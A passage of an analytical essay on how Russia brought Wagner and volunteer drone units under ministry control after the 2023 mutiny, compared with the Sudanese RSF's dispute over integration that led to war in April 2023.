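In Syria, where Russia had a large military presence, the authorities could tell Wagner to sign contracts with the ministry or leave. To win back its oil and gas contracts, Wagner joined Chinese firms in offering to run them for 10 per cent of the revenue instead of 25. Prigozhin's son Pavel, who had become head of Wagner in September 2023, also looked for work outside the ministry's control. His negotiators described talks with about a dozen possible clients, from Venezuela to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but such lists are partly advertising.

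The Kremlin also planned a civilian body, the Africa Alliance, to combine humanitarian projects with business opportunities for Russian companies. Giustozzi and Lewis doubted that it would achieve much, since Russia's direct development aid to Africa had been no more than $27 million a year in 2012–17.

### Libya, Burkina Faso and Niger

The handover in Libya was easy because a ceasefire was holding. A Russian envoy assured Haftar that the men and money would stay and only the leadership would change. Redut took over training and oil-site security, and the Africa Corps took over much of the rest.

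Burkina Faso had never accepted Wagner. Its leader, Ibrahim Traoré, was wary of the group, and his government did not want Wagner to penetrate its economy as it had the Central African Republic's. A week after Prigozhin's death, a delegation under Yevkurov arrived in the capital, and by January 2024 about 100 Africa Corps instructors were in the country. The first 100 men reached Niger that April, after its junta broke with the United States. In Burkina Faso, the ministry won a client that Prigozhin had failed to win, which a simple trade-off between loyalty and effectiveness would not predict. Niger is weaker evidence because the coup there took place only a month before Prigozhin died, which left him little time to win over the junta.

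### Mali and the defeat at Tinzaouaten

Mali's junta paid for Wagner in cash, at about $10 million a month according to private security analysts cited by AP. The ministry wanted to transfer all of Wagner's men in Mali to Redut. The junta resisted, and Wagner strengthened its case in November 2023 by helping the Malian army retake Kidal, a northern town held by Tuareg separatists.

After long talks with Averyanov, Wagner reached a compromise with the ministry in early 2024. The group stayed in Mali, but the ministry gained a say in who commanded Wagner's units. It also began supplying, free of charge, the heavy weapons that Wagner had been renting. One Wagner source said that the group resented this and was in secret talks with the junta about becoming independent. An analyst told Giustozzi and Lewis that Russian planners also saw an advantage in keeping Wagner's name, because they were not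 confident of winning the war in central Mali and preferred any defeat to be a private company's. The mutiny had made it easier to treat Wagner as separate from the state.

In late July 2024 a convoy of Malian soldiers and Wagner fighters moved towards Tinzaouaten, a settlement on the Algerian border. Tuareg rebels ambushed it on 25 July, then regrouped when a dust storm interrupted the fighting. On 27 July they overwhelmed the convoy, while fighters from JNIM, an affiliate of al-Qaeda, attacked men trying to retreat. The Kyiv Independent's *Wagner confirms deaths of soldiers in Mali, blames battle defeat on 'sandstorm'* reports that Telegram accounts linked to Wagner admitted heavy losses, including that of a local commander.

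The two sides gave very different casualty figures, and The New York Times made its own estimates:

| Deaths | Rebel coalition | Malian or Russian side | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner fighters | 84 | heavy losses, no total | at least 46 |
| Malian soldiers | 47 | significant losses, no total | at least 24 |
| Rebels | 9 | more than 20 | 18 |

Better evidence on the Russian dead appeared in November 2026, after two hacking groups obtained death certificates from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. According to RFI's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says*, the records list 70 Russians who died on 27 July 2024, the last day of the battle. Since that count excludes the earlier days, the rebels' figure of 84 may not be much too high. A former Wagner fighter had told the BBC that as many as 82 died.

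John Lechner, a researcher whom Notte cites, thinks the half-finished handover led to the ambush, because the Africa Corps was running command and control while Wagner's leaders were in the field. If he is right, the defeat is evidence against having two sets of commanders rather than against ministry control. Lechner also thinks the defeat helped officers who wanted Russia to avoid such risky operations and concentrate on training.

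Wagner's independence in Mali ended soon afterwards. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner later concluded that every Russian unit there had effectively worked under the Africa Corps since August 2024. On 6 June 2025 Wagner announced that it had accomplished its mission and was leaving, but few men left. Daily Maverick's *Russia's Wagner mercenary group has failed in Mali, says The Sentry* (2025) reports that the number of fighters would stay about the same, because many had already signed contracts with the Russian state. In *What does the Wagner Group's exit from Mali mean for Russian activity* (2025), published by the conflict monitor ACLED, analyst Héni Nsaibia describes the departure as political rebranding more than a response to military losses.

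### Why the Central African Republic kept Wagner

Yevkurov and Averyanov were blunter in the Central African Republic. They told officials that Wagner no longer had Moscow's support and would have to settle its problems with the Russian state before mining any more gold. Touadéra asked Moscow to keep supplying the group, and Moscow relented. Wagner's men there signed no new contracts with the ministry. Redut took over some work, but Wagner kept the Ndassima gold mine and most of the diamond trade.

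In 2025, Moscow again tried to persuade the Central African Republic to replace Wagner with the Africa Corps. The North Africa Post's *CAR defies Kremlin push to replace Wagner with state-run Africa Corps* describes several visits by a Russian deputy defence minister that year. Officials told AP that Russia wanted them to accept the Africa Corps and pay for it. AP's *Russia asks Central African Republic to replace Wagner with Moscow's Africa Corps* (2025) reports that the government thought Wagner more effective and preferred to pay in minerals.

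The price was a serious obstacle for such a poor country. RMF24's *800 tys. dolarów tygodniowo za ochronę?*, a Polish report that relies on the newsletter Africa Intelligence, gives a cost of at least $800,000 a week, or about $3.5 million a month, and a signing deadline of 31 December 2025. In January 2026 Al Jazeera's Arabic service, summarising a Le Monde article, reported that Moscow was demanding $4 million to $15 million a month, that Wagner still had about 1,500 men in the country, and that Sytyi had become a personal adviser to the president.

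By late November 2026, both Wagner and the Africa Corps were in the Central African Republic. In AFP's *In C.Africa, Russia's Wagner Group muscles in on daily life*, a minister close to Touadéra confirms that the Africa Corps arrived under an agreement and says Wagner's men, who know the terrain, generally guide the newcomers. Sytyi reportedly runs a company that sells Russian-made beer, water and vodka in the capital.

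Mining income makes Wagner harder for Moscow to cut off in the Central African Republic than it was in Mali, where the group relied on the junta's payments and the ministry's weapons. Parens points out in *Russia's Bumpy Road to El Dorado* that neither Wagner nor the Africa Corps gained control of Mali's gold mines. allAfrica's *How Russia Lost the Ability to Leave the Central African Republic* (August 2026) goes too far when it argues that Wagner's network there has become autonomous because its mining income pays for its guards, since Moscow stopped the group's salaries for two months in 2023 by freezing its accounts. Moscow also had less reason to force a takeover in the Central African Republic, where the rebels were weak and Russian officials saw little strategic importance.

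### Mali in 2026

The Africa Corps took over a worsening war in Mali. JNIM imposed a fuel blockade on Bamako, the capital, and destroyed more than 100 tankers in the blockade's first months. The Africa Corps escorted fuel into the city, and Mali reportedly pays for the escorts with mining concessions and gold-refining deals, according to allAfrica's *What Russia's Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026).

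On 25 April 2026 JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg-led separatist group, attacked several places across Mali at once and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. The Rosstat records list 43 Russians who died that day, some of them at Gao, where rebels shot down a Russian helicopter, as the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports. By the next morning the Russians had left Kidal, which they had helped to capture in 2023. The Russians and the Malian army retook it on 6 October.

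Travel by road remained dangerous. Dagens' *200 of Putin's troops ambushed*, which relies on Reuters, describes a July attack near Anefis on a convoy of more than 200 Africa Corps fighters. The Russians increasingly used aircraft and drones. Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* cites a study by Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation, which used ACLED's data. It found that air strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week in the year before the April offensive to nearly 16 a week after it, and that deaths from the strikes rose from just under 25 a week to more than 60.

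Garofalo (2026), in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia's Africa Corps Strategy in Mali*, finds no proof that the Africa Corps has become ineffective or that Russia is losing its military position. He sees the force's main difficulty as turning firepower into lasting control of territory.

### Did state control make the force worse?

If the loyalty-effectiveness trade-off holds, the Africa Corps should be safer for the Kremlin than Wagner but less effective in the field. The gain in safety is hard to measure because Wagner's African units had never rebelled. But Moscow did end the arrangement that let Wagner's men in Mali discuss independence with a foreign government.

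The Africa Corps has fallen far short of its originally announced goal of 20,000 men. UA.News' *Rosja utrzymuje w Afryce do 6 tysięcy żołnierzy w ośmiu krajach* reports one researcher's estimate from late 2026 of 5,000 to 6,000 Russians in eight African countries, perhaps 1,500 of them Wagner's men in the Central African Republic. The total is still at least as large as Wagner's African force before the mutiny.

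Russia's force in Mali fell to about 1,000 in mid-2024, half of Wagner's 2023 strength there, and then recovered to about 2,500 by November 2026. The war in Ukraine is a likelier cause of the fall than state control, because Wagner was still operating in Mali under its own name then. British defence intelligence reported in May 2024 that Africa Corps members had gone to fight in Russia's offensive near Kharkiv, and Redut was short of men as well. There is less evidence of a later withdrawal. Scavo (2026), in *Nei deserti la Russia scopre i limiti del conflitto per procura*, found no solid public confirmation that Moscow had recalled hundreds of men from Mali to the Donbas.

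The clearest change is that the Russians fought less often. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, cites ACLED data showing that battles involving Russians in Mali fell from 537 in 2024 to 402 in 2025. The magazine calls this a drop of more than 33 per cent, but the drop is 25 per cent by its own figures. In early 2026 it counted 24 incidents a month, down from about 45 battles a month in 2024, though "incidents" and "battles" may not be the same category. Notte also found that the Africa Corps preferred training and routine security work to Wagner's high-risk missions. Malian officials had already complained in 2024 that the ministry was reluctant to approve operations.

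This caution began with the new force rather than immediately after the mutiny. ACLED's *The Wagner Group's new life after the death of Yevgeny Prigozhin* (2024) shows that violence involving Russian mercenaries in Africa doubled in the last quarter of 2023 and stayed above its earlier level in the first half of 2024. In those months Wagner still did most of the fighting in Mali and was capturing towns in the north.

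The ministry has a plausible reason to be more careful. As Marten noted, the Africa Corps mixes regular soldiers with former Wagner men, so its losses are more likely to provoke objections at home. Even so, the Rosstat records contain 349 Russian deaths in Mali between September 2023 and September 2026, a toll that Lou Osbourn of All Eyes on Wagner puts at more than 10 per cent of the force. Because men rotate in and out, each man's risk of dying on a single tour was lower.

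State control has not clearly made the Russians less violent towards civilians either. According to ACLED data in ADF Magazine, Wagner and Malian soldiers caused 1,443 civilian casualties from January 2024 to June 2025, or about 80 a month. Reuters' *Burkina, Mali troops kill more civilians than jihadists do, data shows* (2026) reports that the Malian army and both Russian forces killed 918 civilians in 2025, or about 77 a month. The two periods overlap by almost half a year, so the small difference means little. Neither figure separates the Russians' victims from the army's. The Soufan Center (2025) judged that extreme violence, including the burning of villages, continued after the handover. The growth in air strikes since April 2026 has probably made the violence towards civilians worse, although the weekly death counts include fighters too.

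In the Central African Republic, a local paramilitary leader told Giustozzi and Lewis that human rights violations had fallen after Prigozhin's death. Wagner was still in charge there but faced few rebels. This suggests that the intensity of the war affects the level of abuse at least as much as who employs the fighters.

The insurgents in Mali also grew stronger during the handover. JNIM and the separatists fought as allies in 2026 and attacked with drones and vehicles driven by suicide bombers. According to LB.ua, Ukraine may have helped by sending about 15 specialists to the rebels, though Kyiv has denied supplying them directly. The Africa Corps had better equipment than Wagner. Scavo describes three large convoys that brought tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment to Bamako in the first five months of 2025. Because both sides changed so much, battlefield results cannot isolate the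 effect of the ministry's control.

The data therefore support the trade-off mainly by suggesting that the Africa Corps was less willing to fight than Wagner. Even that difference may reflect a decision in Moscow to fight less and train more, since many of the fighters were the same men as before. The Africa Corps lost Kidal in a day to a joint attack by Tuareg separatists and JNIM. Wagner had helped take the town from the separatists in 2023 but never had to defend it against such an attack, so the loss does not settle whether Wagner was more effective.

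## How Russia brought volunteer drone units under central command

For the first two years of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many Russian drone pilots officially held other jobs, such as rifleman, medic or sapper. Stepanenko (2024), in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*, found informal drone detachments across the regular army and in the irregular formations that fought beside it. These detachments are the closest Russian case to an autonomous force, although human pilots steered the drones.

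### Drones from donors and workshops

Front-line units formed the volunteer drone detachments as the need arose, without a plan from the Defence Ministry. Volunteers raised money for drones and drove them to the front in their own cars, and volunteer organisations trained the pilots. Some detachments had powerful patrons. BARS-33, a reserve unit, had ties to the Airborne Forces and backing from occupation officials in Kherson. Another, a women's battalion called Borz, belonged to Redut, the mercenary network that took in some of Wagner's commanders. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) mentions a project called Judgement Day, which did important work on drones but relied on volunteers' money.

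Crews valued being free to choose their own equipment because it went out of date quickly. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it through an onboard camera and loses it if the enemy jams its radio frequency. A crew that dealt directly with a workshop could ask for a model suited to the jamming on its stretch of front. The ministry was slow to meet such requests, according to a drone operator and volunteer who spoke in February 2024, and it struggled to mass-produce designs that had worked on a small scale.

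The ministry set up an early drone centre of its own in late 2023, at the base of the Sudoplatov volunteer battalion in occupied Ukraine, and by November it claimed to have trained about 300 operators there. In April 2024 soldiers complained that the centre's drones used a single frequency and that nearly a third fell to the ground after launch.

The informal system also had serious faults. A specialist quoted in The War Zone's *Russia Creates New Military Branch Dedicated To Drone Warfare* said it lacked official standards and had an uneven supply of drones and qualified pilots. The system also gave dishonest superiors an excuse to collect money. A soldier in a regiment's drone unit told Mediazona (2024) that he had paid 90,000 roubles for drones that never arrived, and that his commanders sent him to the front line after he refused to pay more.

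The detachments also took men from the infantry. Russian military bloggers described companies with only 20 assault infantrymen and 70 informal drone operators, signallers and evacuation specialists. Stepanenko thinks the ministry wanted some of these men back for its high-casualty frontal assaults.

### Ernest and Goodwin

Lieutenant Colonel Sergei Gritsai, known as Ernest, and Junior Sergeant Dmitry Lysakovsky, known as Goodwin, flew drones for the 87th Separate Rifle Regiment near Pokrovsk, though they were officially listed as snipers. Both were well known among pro-war bloggers and had openly criticised their commanders. In September 2024 they recorded a video saying that the command had disbanded their reconnaissance unit and was sending skilled operators into assaults as infantry. They died soon afterwards in a frontal assault. Mediazona dates their deaths to mid-September. Stepanenko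 dates them to the beginning of the month, which fits better with the inquiry that Defence Minister Andrei Belousov reportedly opened on 14 September.

Many bloggers believed that the regiment's commander had sent the two men to die as a punishment. The video supports their account of what happened to the unit, but it cannot prove the commander's motive, since he may have sent the men because the army was short of infantry. Bloggers also described other drone operators, signallers and engineers who had died in assaults that autumn, some sent as a punishment and others because of the shortage. Russian war correspondents wrote of "serial murders of personnel, masked as meat-grinder assaults".

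Yet some of the angriest bloggers wanted more central organisation, because they blamed the deaths on the lack of proper rules for selecting and using specialists. The inquiry gave them some support, as Belousov reportedly sided with the command because the detachment was informal and commanders had the authority to use its members in their official roles. Working outside the official structure had given Ernest and Goodwin freedom, but it also meant that the army did not have to treat them as drone operators. Moscow courts later used Wagner's "uncertain legal status" against its veterans similarly.

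Bloggers also connected the deaths to a new drone centre the ministry was building, though they disagreed about how. Some noted that the ministry formed a new drone platoon in the same regiment shortly afterwards, which suggested that it had removed the old detachment to make room. A former instructor of convict assault troops said instead that officers had discussed moving the detachment to a central "technical and military methodological center" in August, but that the regiment's command had prevented it. Another blogger speculated that field commanders were sending specialists into assaults to sabotage the centre before it could take their men.

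None of this is firm evidence, and the last claim is a guess. But if the former instructor was right, central command might have saved the two men. The disobedient agent would have been their own regiment, which kept its specialists from the ministry and used them up as infantry.

### The Rubikon centre

The new centre was Rubikon, formally the Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies. Belousov, who had replaced Shoigu in May 2024, established it by order on 2 August. According to TASS (2024), the ministry built it around an existing drone combat unit. Sokolov (2026) writes in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* that it comes under a ministry directorate for research and special projects, and that Deputy Defence Minister Aleksei Krivoruchko reportedly supervises the centre. By April 2025 each of Russia's six groups of forces in the war had a Rubikon detachment, and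 two more answered to General Gerasimov's overall command.

Rubikon develops drones, trains instructors, studies combat footage and fights. It pays its members about as much as special forces, gets equipment directly from manufacturers and can take crews from ordinary regiments. The ministry gave its own unit much of the freedom the volunteers had valued, and far more money. Rubikon resembles the "pocket of effectiveness" that Zavadskaya and Lassila saw in Wagner, except that the ministry appoints its commander and controls its budget.

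In October 2024 the ministry claimed that Rubikon's teams had destroyed more than 400 pieces of Ukrainian equipment and about 800 other targets (TASS, *Russia’s Rubicon UAV technology teams operating in special military op area*). Better evidence comes from Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian organisation that supports aerial reconnaissance. In comments that RFE/RL (2025) reported, she called Rubikon "Russia's best technological unit", praised its management, training and choice of people, and contrasted them with the "chaos" on most of Ukraine's own front.

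The Foreign Policy Research Institute credits Rubikon with a key part in retaking the area around Sudzha in Russia's Kursk region, where its crews attacked Ukrainian supply lines. Later in 2025, parts of several detachments supported the offensive around Pokrovsk by making it hard for Ukrainian brigades to supply their positions. Russia took most of the town but did not break through.

### A separate branch for drones

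On 16 December 2024, Belousov announced a new branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Its deputy commander, Sergei Ishtuganov, said in November 2025 that its regiments and battalions were fighting "under a unified plan" (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces*, 2025). Nine months later Putin admitted that the branch was still incomplete.

On the same day, 5 August 2026, he gave the command to Colonel General Denis Lyamin. Russian media had earlier reported that the post would go to Yuri Vaganov, a businessman from the Moscow region. Meduza's *Putin has reshuffled Russia's military command. Here's what you need to know* (2026) found it unclear whether Vaganov had ever been formally appointed. NeMoskva (2026) reports complaints that Vaganov took operators from the front and left fighting units without reconnaissance and cover.

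The branch is less centralised than its name suggests. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) lists eight brigades whose parent commands analysts have identified. Five belong to military districts, one to the Airborne Forces and two to the reserve of the Supreme Commander-in-Chief, Vladimir Putin. In *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects the reform to produce about 190 battalions, most of them inside the ground forces, Airborne Forces and naval infantry. Local commanders will therefore continue to direct most drone crews in battle.

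The ministry has taken more control over what crews receive before they fight:

- **Personnel:** Rubikon and the new branch can draw crews from other units, and the ministry has been setting criteria for who counts as a drone operator.
- **Supply:** The ministry is trying to bring small manufacturers and volunteer projects into its own procurement. In late 2024 the command restricted volunteers' use of personal vehicles for deliveries, and reportedly threatened to send soldiers and volunteers who ignored the rule into assaults.
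- **Training:** Rubikon trains instructors and passes new tactics to the rest of the army, where volunteer organisations used to teach whatever they thought best.
- **Software:** Belousov said in June 2026 that the ministry was introducing a common data system for all unmanned units, according to Sputnik's *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units* (2026).

Russia's drone forces grew rapidly as the ministry took control. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, put the Russian force at 86,000 people at the start of 2026 and 114,000 on 1 May, an increase of about a third in four months. He expected it to reach Moscow's reported target of 168,000 by the end of the year. Rubikon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to roughly 5,000 a year later. Brovdi also expected central production to put more drones at the front. But in The Kyiv Independent's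 *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026), he doubted that Moscow could command them centrally from a distance.

### Did central command make the drones less effective?

Stepanenko warned in December 2024 that the reform might slow innovation and separate drone crews from the infantry and artillery they worked with, though she said Russia might solve these problems in the long term. Eight months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) judged that new Russian drone tactics were giving Russia important battlefield advantages. The general decline she feared had not happened by then, but drones might have improved just as much without the reform.

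Belousov claimed in June 2026 that the new troops used drones about three times as effectively as conventional units. Even if the figure is right, the comparison is biased towards central command, because Rubikon could choose its recruits, had plenty of drones, and took some of its crews from the regiments that now look worse beside it. It also had to lower its standards as it expanded. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects Rubikon's growth to weaken reconnaissance and fire support in ordinary units, so any improvement in its results may come partly at their expense.

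Sokolov thinks the Russian system can mobilise resources quickly but struggles to keep innovating. The fighting in 2026 is a poor test of this, because in February Ukraine persuaded Elon Musk to disable the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using. Russian drone crews would have had trouble communicating under any command structure.

### Human control of weapons with AI functions

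Russian military writers distinguish automating a weapon, which includes remote control, from its "intellectualisation", which means adding machine learning so it can adapt to new situations. Rubikon has groups working on computer vision and artificial intelligence, and Belousov calls military AI one of the ministry's priority projects.

Russia's official position is that losing meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons would be unacceptable, and that the people who operate or program them are responsible for their use. But Russian diplomats have avoided any binding treaty on such weapons, and they argue that states cannot easily define meaningful control without politicising the question. In July 2022 they told the United Nations that highly automated weapons could strike more accurately and were free of human weaknesses, including panic, revenge, and moral and religious attitudes.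 This is in tension with the official position, since a human operator's moral judgement is a large part of what human control is supposed to preserve.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the ministry applies its position. In 2022, Russia adopted a concept for weapons that use AI, but the document appears to be secret. The national code of AI ethics is voluntary and covers only civilian systems.

Russia's drone forces still need many people. A standard Rubikon detachment has 474 posts, and most of its FPV quadcopter teams have three members. The ministry therefore has to make sure that pilots and their commanders obey it, even if it later automates some of their work.

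### Fear of armed groups or ordinary military need?

Stepanenko writes that the treatment of the drone detachments "closely resembles" the ministry's attempt to subordinate Wagner. In both cases the ministry restricted independent supplies and broke up units that had worked well. But she gives no evidence that the mutiny caused the drone reform.

There are also reasons to doubt that the mutiny prompted Russia to centralize its drone units. The drone detachments were small and mostly scattered among regiments, and a commander could disband one with an order, as happened to Ernest and Goodwin's. Nobody could have broken up Wagner so easily in June 2023. The contract order issued shortly before the mutiny and the oath introduced after it already covered volunteer formations. Rubikon appeared more than 13 months after the mutiny but less than two months after Ukraine officially launched its Unmanned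 Systems Forces. Putin confirmed that Russia was considering a similar branch when a journalist asked him about Ukraine's example.

Ordinary military needs would explain most of the reform. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service thinks Russia wanted to centralise command and oversight, absorb improvised units and standardise their tactics. Ukraine had similar needs, though it had not had a mutiny. Its programme of elite drone regiments and brigades, the Drone Line, also took many of the best pilots from ordinary brigades, which weakened those brigades for a time.

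Ukraine, however, began more gently. The first commander of its drone branch, Vadym Sukharevsky, promised in 2024 not to take existing drone units from their brigades, which he said would be "destructive". Russia disbanded detachments it could have registered and supplied. The need for common standards does not explain that decision, but a shortage of infantry explains it at least as well as fear of a revolt. The restrictions on volunteers' deliveries are the best evidence that the ministry also wanted control for its own sake, because they cut off help that front-line units still needed.

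The ministry seems fairly unconcerned about the drone commanders it appoints itself having personal followings. When Colonel Sergei Budnikov left Rubikon to lead the 50th Unmanned Systems Brigade, about 600 people moved with him. But he was a career officer whose men depended on the ministry for their pay and drones, and he had no company or private income to keep them on if it dismissed him.

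## Sudan in April 2023: a demand for integration that led to war

General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, led the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), an armed auxiliary of the Sudanese state. Unlike Russia's drone commanders, he had a private income large enough to fund an army. On 15 April 2023, ten weeks before Wagner marched on Moscow, the RSF and the regular army began fighting in the capital, Khartoum, after months of argument about merging the two forces. They were still fighting in December 2026.

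### How Bashir built a second army

Omar al-Bashir, an army officer, took power in a coup in 1989 and ruled Sudan for 30 years. When rebels rose against his government in Darfur, in the west, in 2003, he armed nomadic Arab militias, who became known as the Janjaweed. They held back the rebels by burning villages and massacring their inhabitants. This suited the army at first. Drawing on more than 100 interviews with soldiers, spies and politicians, Verhoeven (2023) argues in *Surviving revolution and democratisation* that leaving the ugliest fighting to militias let the generals keep their image as nation-builders and pass the legal risks to others.

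The militias were never very obedient. After they became notorious abroad, Bashir disowned them, and some began to mutiny, calling themselves "the forgotten soldiers", according to the Sudan specialist de Waal (2023). Bashir won them back with an amnesty and money. In 2013 he reorganised them as the RSF, put Hemedti in command and attached the force directly to the presidency. A 2017 law gave it legal standing, which Wagner never had in Russia.

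Bashir wanted the RSF as a counterweight to the army and to the powerful intelligence service. He had survived an attempted coup in 1990, and he was wanted by the International Criminal Court over Darfur, so losing office could have meant prison. His generals advised him to dissolve the RSF or at least keep it away from the capital, but he brought it to Khartoum for his own protection. According to the Al Jazeera opinion article *How al-Bashir and Putin pressed the self-destruct button*, he used to call Hemedti "my protector".

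In April 2019, after four months of mass protests, Hemedti helped to remove Bashir. In Verhoeven's account, Hemedti and the intelligence chief, Salah Gosh, had both decided that the government could not be saved. The army's generals joined them partly because they feared being outflanked. Counterbalancing protects a ruler as long as each force expects the others to defend him, but in Khartoum each had reason to expect that the others would abandon Bashir, and none wanted to be the last to do so.

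### Gold and the war in Yemen

Bashir had paid for Hemedti's loyalty by letting him take over gold mines in Darfur. In 2017 the government tried to merge the Border Guards, a militia under the older Janjaweed commander Musa Hilal, into the RSF. The attempt brought Hilal's tribe into conflict with Hemedti. That November the authorities arrested Hilal and handed his mining assets to the RSF (Lechner, *A History of Outsourced Violence*, 2025). Hemedti then received permission to sell gold. *Generals in Their Labyrinth* (Hage Ali and Ali, 2023) reports that gold was the RSF's biggest source of funding by April 2023.

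Hemedti also earned money by sending men abroad. From 2015 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) needed ground troops for their war against the Houthi movement in Yemen. Sudan sent a battalion of regular soldiers under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who later became head of the army. The UAE then made a separate deal with Hemedti for a much larger force, according to *War in Sudan 15 April 2023* (Assal, 2023). Lechner puts the number of Sudanese fighters in Yemen at up to 40,000, a figure not limited to the RSF. The deployments gave Hemedti's men combat experience and gave him personal ties to Gulf rulers. Army commanders warned Bashir that the RSF was becoming a "state within the state".

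### Two years or ten

After Bashir's fall, Burhan headed the ruling council with Hemedti as his deputy, and each needed the other. On 3 June 2019 security forces, mostly from the RSF, broke up a sit-in outside army headquarters and reportedly killed more than 100 protesters. Verhoeven cites evidence that army leaders may have set a trap for the RSF by promising support and then withholding part of it. This is hard to verify, since each side had reason to blame the other. Either way, the massacre exposed Hemedti to prosecution under any fully civilian government, so he had to rely on Burhan for protection.

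In October 2021 the two generals overthrew the civilian prime minister together. Protests continued, foreign donors froze their support, and on 5 December 2022 both men signed a framework agreement with civilian parties. It provided for a single professional army that included the RSF, and required soldiers to give up business outside the defence sector. Courts would deal with the killing of protesters, and a civilian head of state would hold supreme command during a two-year transition. The signatories left the details of the merger for later talks.

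Those talks began in late March 2023 and soon broke down. A memorandum of 15 March had allowed "a maximum of 10 years" for integration, according to Sudan Tribune's *No agreement without clear schedules for RSF integration*. The army now proposed two, so the RSF could present its demand as a change of terms. The army, police and intelligence service walked out over the lack of a timetable. The New Arab's *The deadly power struggle between Sudan's rival generals* reports that Volker Perthes, the UN envoy, suggested five years and both generals refused. The parties twice failed to sign a final agreement, then missed the 11 April deadline for naming a civilian government.

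Assal thinks the more serious quarrel was about who would command the RSF until it merged with the army. The army wanted the RSF to report to its own commander, Burhan, while the RSF wanted to report to the civilian head of state. If Burhan had gained command at once, he could have replaced the RSF's officers and moved its units, and a ten-year timetable would have been of little use to Hemedti. A civilian president with no troops of his own could hardly have made the RSF do anything, so Hemedti would have stayed independent until the merger was complete. This may be why Perthes's compromise failed, since it proposed a timetable between the two sides' demands but did not settle who would command the RSF.

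The army had also objected to paramilitary forces long before Hemedti rose to the top. In February 1989 the army chief and about 150 officers demanded an end to armed groups outside the regular chain of command, and a few months later some of their colleagues overthrew the government. In the spring of 2023 an army spokesman said there could be no agreement "when there are two armies in the country", as Radio Dabanga's *Signing of Sudan’s Final Agreement postponed over SAF-RSF differences* reports.

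### Why each side had reason to strike first

Hemedti faced the same commitment problem as Prigozhin, and he had seen what happened to others in his position. Musa Hilal had lost his mines and his freedom after the government tried to merge his militia. After 2019 the intelligence service had to give up its armed wing and many of its companies, and the army gained the most. The generals had also backed regulation of the gold trade and a withdrawal from Yemen, both of which threatened Hemedti's income. Burhan, for his part, worried that if the merger took ten years, Hemedti could spend them recruiting men and buying weapons.

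Their forces were also camped in the same city, which made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generals are dividing power worth 100, that a war would cost each of them 20, and that whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time. Striking first is then worth 60 − 20 = 40, and being attacked is worth 40 − 20 = 20. If they share power equally in peace, each gets 50, so neither wants a war. Now let p be one general's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. Waiting is worth

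50(1 − p) + 20p = 50 − 30p,

which is less than 40 once p is above one-third. A general who would rather have peace may therefore attack because he thinks there is a fair chance that his rival will.

The dispute over the timetable made this worse. If a two-year merger would leave Hemedti with only 35, he does better to strike even if he is certain that Burhan will not. The same is true of Burhan if a ten-year delay would leave him with 35. A date in between could satisfy both men, but only if each trusted the other to honor it.

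In early April the RSF sent troops to Merowe, a town with an air base where Egyptian fighter jets were stationed. The RSF had few aircraft or tanks, and Egypt was the army's main foreign supporter. Hemedti may have wanted to protect his men from air attack. The army could easily have seen the move as the first step of a coup, and it reacted strongly.

Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April. The army says the RSF mutinied to seize power, while the RSF says Islamist officers attacked one of its bases south of the city. In July 2023, de Waal described a failed RSF putsch, but a month later Assal considered it unproven who had fired first. The model can't settle the question, because it implies that both men had a reason to attack.

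The dispute over integration was not the only cause of the war. The framework agreement provided for dismantling what was left of Bashir's regime, so Islamists from his old government stood to lose from it, and their opponents accused them of stirring up the dispute. Jonas Horner, an independent analyst quoted in New Lines Magazine's *In Sudan a deadly reckoning for rival forces*, did not think the war was inevitable, though he called Bashir's "unshackling of Hemedti" fateful.

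### The war by late 2026

The RSF failed to take Khartoum quickly but occupied much of it. The army recaptured the greater Khartoum area in May 2025. On 26 October that year the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last base in Darfur. A year later the army held the north and centre of the country, and the RSF held Darfur and parts of the south. Estimates of the dead range from 40,000 to 250,000, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*, a range so wide that it mainly reflects how hard it is to count the deaths.

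The UN's figures for displaced people are firmer. In November 2026 its refugee and migration agencies reported that about 8.6 million people were displaced inside Sudan and more than 4.6 million had fled abroad (*Millions of displaced Sudanese risk losing shelter as funds run low*, 2026). More than 5.2 million others had gone home, often to ruined houses. The fighting was still spreading in places. In Blue Nile state, in the south-east, the number of displaced people rose from around 120,000 in mid-October to over 257,000 by 25 November, according to UN figures in Anews' *15.4M people in Sudan need shelter, basic relief supplies* (2026).

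### Why one crisis lasted a day and the other became a war

Several writers noticed the resemblance as soon as Wagner turned back. Jason Pack, a Libya specialist, wrote in NATO and Global Enduring Disorder's *Prigozhin’s abortive coup signals open season on Putin* that the contract order to Wagner was "exactly the same dynamic" that had started Sudan's war. That is fair as a description of the trigger. In both countries a rich commander with battle-hardened men faced a demand to put them under a rival he distrusted. Their circumstances were otherwise very different:

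| | Wagner in June 2023 | RSF in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 8,000 to 25,000 men in the mutiny | up to 100,000 by some estimates |
| Money | mostly the state budget | mainly gold |
| Territory at home | none | a strong base in Darfur |
| Position at the start | about 1,000 km from Moscow | already inside Khartoum |
| Ruler above both rivals | Putin | none |

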